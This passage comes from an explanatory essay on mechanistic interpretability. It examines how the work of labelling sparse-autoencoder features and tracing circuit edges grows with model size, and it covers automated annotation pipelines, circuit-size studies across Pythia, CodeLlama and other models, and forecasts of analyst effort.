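The researchers made other mistakes of this kind. They struggled to tell apart features that detect approximate sizes on different scales, and to tell whether a feature responds only to a few inputs or merely appears to because those inputs are common in the data.

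To correct such labels, Ameisen and colleagues drew three plots for each addition feature. One shows the problems on which the feature is active. A feature for one of the two numbers produces stripes, a feature for a combination such as 6 + 9 produces a grid of points, and a feature for the sum produces diagonal lines. The other two plots show which number tokens directly activate the feature and which answers it directly promotes. Two of the three plots used to label a single feature therefore describe its connections to other parts of the network.

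Nearby text also becomes less useful for explaining neurons in deeper layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. They then measured how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an analyst who reads only a few words around a neuron's activation will often miss the words that caused it.

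Labelling can therefore depend on interactions too. If labelling a feature means examining ten of its neighbours, a graph with 200 features requires 2,000 checks. If each feature in a larger model has 50 relevant neighbours, labelling 200 features requires 10,000 checks. Researchers who recorded their time under "labelling" and "tracing edges" separately would count some of the work on connections as work on features.

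However, Ameisen and colleagues could find significant structure in their graphs even with imperfect labels. Features in larger dictionaries were also easier to interpret, according to two tests judged by Claude. In one test, Claude saw the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then had to say which feature a new set of texts belonged to. In the other, it saw two similar prompts and had to say which one had activated a given feature. These results suggest that adding features to a dictionary doesn't necessarily make each one harder to label, but neither test measures how easy it is to identify a feature's role in a circuit.

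### Two hours for 20,000 edges

An analyst who spends two hours on a pruned graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has 24 seconds per node, or about a third of a second per edge. Nobody can understand an edge in a third of a second, so analysts must be leaving most edges unread.

Ameisen and colleagues describe an interface that lets a researcher follow the main paths, return to earlier nodes and look up a feature when it becomes relevant. The time a researcher spends on interactions therefore depends partly on how easily they can find the important edges, which a count of edges doesn't measure.

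The researchers say that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, and they identify several contributing problems. Merging features into supernodes by hand is laborious and probably loses information. It also makes results harder to reuse, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. The labels are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

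As a result, the researchers struggle to turn a graph into a short account. They say their published accounts simplify an understanding that is itself limited. The reported hours therefore cover only a partial explanation. A complete one would take longer, and the extra time might grow much faster with the number of edges, because analysts would also have to explain the edges they now skip.

### Annotation by a language model

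Patel and colleagues automated the labelling and grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI. They used graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, GPT-5 mini received five texts that activate it and the output tokens it most strongly promotes and suppresses, and wrote a short description. It then grouped the descriptions in three steps:

1. It named groups for the 50 most influential features, leaving out any that seemed irrelevant.
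2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, and put each one in an existing group, a new group or no group.
3. It merged groups that meant the same thing, dropped irrelevant ones and moved misplaced features.

The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one of ten feature descriptions that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five of ten texts that activate features in the group.

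| Groups made by | Correct features | Correct texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 81% | 82% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93% | 83% | 26.4 |
| Random selection | 22% | 55% | – |

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones on texts and better on features. But the feature test gives higher scores to groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the members of a useful group may not, as in Ameisen and colleagues' supernode for Michael Jordan, which includes a "synergy" feature. A person who groups features by their role could therefore get a lower score for a better explanation.

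A second experiment came closer to testing the circuit. The researchers used 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, half of which involved a country instead of a state. The pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

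Annotation cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585, so the cost was low and grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. This is the clearest published case of annotation cost growing with features, but it follows from the design of the pipeline, which ignores how features influence one another, as well as their layers and token positions. A graph with the same features and ten times as many edges would cost the same to annotate.

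Leaving out the features' connections makes the explanations worse for some tasks. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the circuit's known structure. Ameisen and colleagues had needed the connections to label features correctly on this task, and Patel and colleagues suggest adding such information to the pipeline. If GPT-5 mini received each feature's ten strongest links, the work would still grow in proportion to the number of features. If it received every link, the work would grow with the number of links.

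Cheap annotation also lets researchers search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of text from Wikipedia and asked a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to rate how interesting they were. They reviewed the top ten themselves and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before any mention of water. When the researchers let the model being studied continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Annotating all 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 at 5 cents each, while people would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the usual estimate.

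### Grouping features by what they do

Birardi and Paulo label features from how they respond to new prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five "probe" prompts that vary them. The researchers then use fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles, based on where it is active. A feature can detect a particular word, detect a family of related words, represent a relationship, or promote an output. They can trace every decision back to a threshold.

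For example, on the prompt about Dallas, one feature in layer 20 is most active on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the five extra prompts used as probes, it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital". The rules therefore label it as a feature for saying "capital". The probes provide information that the original prompt couldn't, and nobody has to examine the feature's edges.

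On the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo report that this subgraph has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt has scores of 0.70 and 0.30, with only 21 features in five groups. The automatic version accounts for more of the computation, as expected with about 22 times as many features, but the human version still accounts for most of the inputs to its nodes.

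Arora and colleagues' method uses connections, but condenses them. For each MLP neuron, they calculate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. They call the two lists an attribution profile. Neurons belong together if both lists are similar:

similarity = 2 × A × C ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the cosine similarity of the input lists and C is the cosine similarity of the output lists, with negative values set to zero. If A is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while a simple average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of 0, so they are less likely to end up in the same group.

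With the profiles, an analyst doesn't have to read every edge. A graph with 500 neurons, 10 input tokens and 5 candidate outputs has 7,500 profile entries, compared with nearly 125,000 possible pairs of neurons. The number of entries grows in proportion to the number of neurons, even though each entry adds up the effects of many paths. Summing these effects hides the steps in between. Two neurons at successive steps of a chain could depend on the same word and promote the same answer, so an analyst would still need the edges to see which comes first.

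Arora and colleagues scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict the profiles of eight groups in the state-capitals circuit. For inputs, the average correlation was about 0.78 for human labels and 0.77 for automatic ones. For outputs, human labels averaged 0.65 and automatic ones 0.81. Some labels scored well below these averages. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the automatic label scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67.

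### Checking more than the labels

Checking every edge in a graph with 20,000 edges would take one experiment per edge. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, which are groups of features, instead. A diagram with eight supernodes has at most 28 links between them, so grouping the features makes checking far less work. The researchers also tried different layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse, because the graph implies much more detailed predictions than such experiments can test.

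Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 automated interventions to check their supernodes. Each time, they suppressed supernodes from one prompt and activated the corresponding supernodes from another, for example to change the answer from one state capital to another. They counted a pair of prompts as a success if the model's continuation contained the new answer. As controls, they changed random features, or the most influential features regardless of their labels.

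| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain relevant features, although the results for painters show that this depends on the task. The researchers also tested human labels on the one state prompt that had them. Of 49 swaps, 40 succeeded with automatic groups for the target state and 38 succeeded with human groups. The groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both cases, so this wasn't a full comparison between human and automatic annotation.

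These success rates are for the best version of each swap. The researchers tried seven combinations of groups for the input, the intermediate step and the answer, and adjusted the strength of the intervention when the default failed. They tuned the strength for the controls in a similar way, so the tuning doesn't explain the difference between the controls and the labelled groups. But a swap could succeed by activating features that promote the new answer directly. It would then confirm the label of that group of features without testing the chain that normally leads to it.

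### An experiment with timed analysts

No published study appears to have timed analysts and related their times to the number of nodes or edges or to path length. Ameisen and colleagues use average path length as their measure of a graph's complexity, but they didn't test with readers whether it predicts how hard the graph is to understand.

In a direct test, analysts would explain graphs that have the same number of nodes but differ in depth and number of edges. For example, every graph could have 60 nodes. Half could have 150 edges and half 600, so that the average node has 5 or 20 connections. Within each half, the average path could be two edges long in some graphs and five in others. Each analyst would work on all four kinds of graph in random order, with a different prompt for each.

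The possible explanations for effort predict different results:

| Effort depends mainly on | More edges | Longer paths |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Little change | Little change |
| Interactions | More time | Little change |
| Length of chains | Little change | More time |
| Number of separate routes | More time | More time, especially with many edges |

The experimenters would measure effort as the time an analyst needs to reach a given accuracy, such as 80%, in predicting the results of interventions they hadn't seen. Without the accuracy requirement, an analyst could finish quickly by overlooking most of the graph. After studying the graph, each analyst should predict, for example, whether suppressing one group would strengthen or weaken another and how the answer would change. The experimenters would then run these interventions on the original model to check the predictions. The questions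 should cover effects across at least two links, to test more than direct effects.

The graphs would also need to be similarly complete, or the ones with fewer edges might be easier because they explain less. The longer chains should contain steps that add information, like the step from Dallas to Texas, because a chain of seven Copenhagen features would make depth look easier to explain than it is. Giving half the analysts ready-made labels would show how much time goes into labelling, and whether labelling takes longer when nodes have more connections.

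A second round could vary the number of nodes while keeping the connections per node constant. If time grew in proportion to the number of nodes in that round, and also grew with the number of edges in the first round, the results would support measuring effort by the number of important interactions, but only for graphs of single prompts.

Researchers could run the same test with language models at much lower cost. Patel and colleagues' pipeline could annotate each graph once with its edges and once without, and a second model could use each annotation to predict the results of the interventions. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the edges add to an explanation, and the number of extra tokens how much reading they add.

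## How would the choice of variable change a forecast from GPT-2 small?

Until someone times analysts at work, anyone forecasting the effort of explaining a larger model has to assume whether it grows with the number of features or the number of feature pairs. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two for a network with twice as many features, and by a factor of 1,000 for one with 1,000 times as many.

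### One starting point, three forecasts

The small model in the earlier example has 10,000 features with 20 important connections each, or 100,000 links. At one minute per link, a complete explanation would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one working year. These round numbers are illustrative, since nobody has explained GPT-2 small completely. Suppose a larger model has 1,000 times as many features.

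| Assumption about connections per feature | Connections per feature | Links | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay fixed | 20 | 100 million | 1,000 |
| They grow as the square root of the feature count | 632 | 3.2 billion | 32,000 |
| They grow in proportion to the feature count | 20,000 | 100 billion | 1 million |

The last row gives the growth in effort if every possible pair mattered, or if any fixed share of the pairs did. In general, effort grows by a factor of 1,000^(1 + a), where a is the exponent for connections per feature. Over this range, each 0.1 added to a doubles the forecast.

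The thousandfold increase in features is an assumption too, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

Longer chains of connections could change the forecast even without any new features. If each step has 20 onward connections, going from three steps to six multiplies the number of possible routes by 8,000. But an analyst who can reuse the explanation of each link only has a chain twice as long to explain.

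### Reuse and automation

An analyst can save time by explaining many similar links together, but this changes the forecast only if the larger model is more repetitive than the small one. If each description covers ten times as many links in the larger model as in the small one, the three growth factors fall to 100, 3,200 and 100,000. To bring the square-root case down to 1,000, each description would have to cover about 32 times as many links.

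Some links, such as those from cities to states, follow the same pattern but differ in content. An analyst can describe the pattern once but still has to list every pair.

Automation makes each link cheaper to explain but doesn't reduce the number of links. At an assumed price of one cent per link, explaining the small model would cost $1,000, and explaining the larger one would cost $1 million, $32 million or $1 billion, depending on the forecast. A low enough price could make any of the three affordable, but the ratios between them would stay the same. If a person reviews one link in every 1,000, that work also grows in proportion to the number of links.

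### Small circuits in large models

Most evidence about scale comes from circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used edge pruning to find a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small that kept 1.2% of the edges, or just under 400. The older ACDC method needed more than 2.6 times as many edges for an equally faithful circuit.

They also studied how CodeLlama-13B evaluates logical expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They found a circuit with 1,041 edges for prompts that give an instruction and one with 1,464 for prompts that give worked examples. Each circuit's accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's. CodeLlama-13B has 121 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but these circuits are only about three to four times as large as the indirect-object circuit. If they made up the same share of their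 model's edges as that circuit does, 1.2%, they would each have about 46,000. But the tasks are different, so we can't infer from this comparison how fast the circuit for a single task grows with model size.

The two CodeLlama circuits share 653 edges, so explaining both involves 1,852 edges instead of 2,505. Bhaskar and colleagues still considered a full interpretation challenging, because even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges.

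In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Out of 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. These 45 are only the last components in the circuit. The researchers did little work on the earlier components and set aside how the model knows the answer.

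Finding those components was easier than understanding them, so even a short list of components can take a lot of work to explain. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The researchers proposed that these heads pick out "the nth item in a list". This explanation worked fairly well for ordinary questions, but it only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

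### The same task in models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, avoided the problem of comparing different tasks. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

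Larger models had circuits with more components, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. But this doesn't show how fast circuits grow, because circuits that grow by a tenth and circuits that grow a hundredfold can both have a correlation of 0.9 with model size. The researchers also averaged over all stages of training, including early ones when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

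Tigges and colleagues also found that models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same three-step algorithm on the indirect-object task, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used. This suggests that component counts may overstate the growth in effort, because an analyst who had worked out the algorithm in a small model would know what to look for in a larger one. The researchers warn that this consistency may not hold for complex tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms.

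A newer study makes it possible to estimate connections per component. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should continue with "D". They extracted 15 circuits from each model and reported the average number of edges, E, and the density, which is the share of possible directed links that are present. If a circuit has k components, then

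density = E ÷ (k × (k − 1))

connections per component = 2E ÷ k

Solving the first equation for k gives the approximate figures in the second and last columns of the table.

| Model | Components in circuit | Edges in circuit | Share of model's edges | Connections per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 53 | 409 | 30.9% | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 119 | 915 | 9.1% | 15 |
| Pythia-160M | 134 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 21 |
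| Pythia-1.4B | 252 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 18 |
| Pythia-410M | 296 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 24 |

Circuits with more components tend to have slightly more connections per component. If connections per component had grown in proportion to the number of components, the largest circuit would have almost 90 per component instead of 24. A line fitted to the five points on logarithmic scales gives an exponent a of about 0.2, at which a thousandfold increase in components would bring a 4,000-fold increase in connections. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to a thousandfold range from five noisy points that cover one task and a sixfold range of circuit sizes.

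The table's order also shows why parameter counts are a poor basis for a forecast. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but only about an eighth as many candidate edges and a much smaller circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) counts 2.2 million edges in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 1.6 million in Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion.

Some of the growth in these circuits may come from the search used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the tokens from common words in some runs and rarer words in others, and got circuits with different edges that performed the same computation. Only 350 edges appeared under all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 268 in Pythia-70M and 872 in Pythia-410M. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so an analyst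 might be able to skip many of the other edges.

### Different searches, different sizes

The search method can affect circuit size more than the choice of model does. In *Query Circuits*, even 300,000 edges of Llama-3-8B seemed too few to reach a certain level of faithfulness to the model's output when a standard method selected them. A better search reached that level with 5,000, a 60-fold difference. By comparison, the largest Pythia circuit in the table has about nine times as many edges as the smallest.

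The forecast also depends on the required level of faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary version of GPT-2 small with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. On the indirect-object task, both versions needed the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness. On "greater than" comparisons, one version needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% and the other needed 8,000. A study that used only one threshold could miss such a difference.

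The count also depends on the unit of analysis. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B average 2,242 neurons or, with the same settings, 226 sparse autoencoder features.

A circuit with few edges may still be harder to explain than its size suggests, because the effect of one edge can depend on another. *Circuit Condensation* tested for such interactions by removing edges in pairs from circuits in retrained models. The median number of interacting partners per edge was 7.4. The same test on circuits from the original models would have needed a median of 55 times as many pairs. A forecast that allows a fixed amount of time per edge leaves out the work of explaining these interactions.

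### How much of the model does one prediction need?

Researchers choose the tasks in these studies partly because they expect to find a neat circuit. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce its predictions on ordinary text. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on passages averaging 40 words.

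Their method, s-Trace, builds a subgraph backwards from the output:

1. Treat each contribution from an attention head, an MLP or the residual stream as an edge, separately for each token. Score it by its share of the total size of everything added at that point.
2. Start at the last token in the last layer, and keep adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the subgraph, until it has s edges.
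3. Set all other edges to zero, run the model, and compare its probabilities for the next token with the original ones.

The researchers found two phases as the subgraph grew. In the construction phase, from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, each addition improved the prediction a lot. At about 0.1%, the subgraph consisted mostly of edges from early layers and could recover the most likely next token. At 1%, it reproduced 40–60% of the probability distribution.

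The refinement phase followed, in which many more edges, mostly from later layers, brought small improvements. Getting much closer to the original distribution took about ten times as many edges.

For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges of this kind. Recovering the most likely token would take about 5,000 of them, and reproducing around half of the distribution would take about 50,000. This tenfold increase is the same as that from raising a from 0 to 1/3 in the thousandfold forecast. Uncertain predictions and rare words also tended to need larger subgraphs.

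We can't tell from these results how the subgraph grows with model size, because the largest models have only twice as many parameters as the smallest. The percentages also don't carry over to other graphs, because the total number of edges grows at different rates. In s-Trace, edges join successive states of the tokens, so for a text of fixed length their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads, and a constant 0.1% would mean linear growth. A constant share would mean quadratic growth in Bhaskar and colleagues' graph, where every component can connect directly to every later one.

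The s-Trace scores measure the size of a contribution, which doesn't establish that the contribution caused the prediction. A better method might find smaller subgraphs.

### Many tasks and hidden features

The number of connections per component that a global explanation has to cover could grow quickly as a model does more tasks, even if the circuit for each task stays small. Suppose that every task in CodeLlama-13B uses 1,000 edges. For one task, the model's 1,640 heads and MLPs would average 1.2 connections each. If 1,000 tasks had no edges in common, together they would use a million edges, or about 1,200 connections per component.

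Overlap between tasks slows this growth. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for identifying indirect objects and naming the colours of objects shared about 78% of their most important heads. But *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate in Qwen3-8B. The separation was clearer when the researchers used the smallest circuits that were at least 85% faithful instead of circuits of a fixed size. We don't know how many largely separate tasks a model can do, or how fast that number grows with the model's size.

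Component graphs also hide the connections between features, because they count the link between two MLPs as one edge however many features the MLPs contain. If each MLP has 1,000 features, that edge can represent up to a million feature links, and with 10,000 features each, up to 100 million. Widening a model without adding heads or layers doesn't change the number of edges in its component graph. For example, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have about 81,000 candidate edges, although the larger model has more than three times as many parameters.

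Estimating *a* for features would require dictionaries of the same type for models of several sizes, and equally complete explanations. If the number of features rose tenfold and the connections needed per feature rose from 20 to 25, *a* would be about 0.1. If the connections per feature rose from 20 to 63 instead, *a* would be about 0.5. No published study appears to have made this comparison, and the count of useful virtual weights in a one-layer model covers only one size.

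### What might a larger model add?

Even a reliable estimate of a from small models could be wrong for larger models if those work differently. Some researchers expect current language models to be vast sparse networks in which each part does something small and dull. If so, explaining them would mean labelling a huge number of parts that are easy to understand one at a time, which suits automation. It would be harder to find the few structures that matter for a particular question.

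The small task circuits fit this picture, but simple features can still have many connections. A feature that only promotes one word could receive input from thousands of other features.

Others doubt that a complete explanation of a small model would reveal much about a large one. A one-layer model trained on children's stories may need little more than statistics about which words follow each other. Its explanation could be a long list of these statistics, with nothing about multi-step reasoning, because the model doesn't do any.

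The smaller versions of Chinchilla lack a multiple-choice skill that the largest one has. When asked for the letter of the right answer, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. The 7-billion version scored somewhat higher, 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues think the skill probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it's inherently hard to learn, so it may not require a new kind of computation.

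Some researchers think it is too early to worry about describing every part of a model. They first want to understand the main mechanisms that let it produce fluent language, well enough to write a simple program that works the same way. The effort would then depend on the number of distinct mechanisms, which could grow much more slowly than the number of features if larger models reuse the same mechanisms.

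New kinds of computation could make a forecast from GPT-2 small too low even if they involved only a minority of features. Suppose 90% of the larger model's features have 20 important connections each, as in the small model, while the other 10% take part in reasoning that the small model can't do and have 1,000 each. The average is then 118, and effort grows 5,900-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Measurements on the small model couldn't reveal this, because it has no features that take part in such reasoning.
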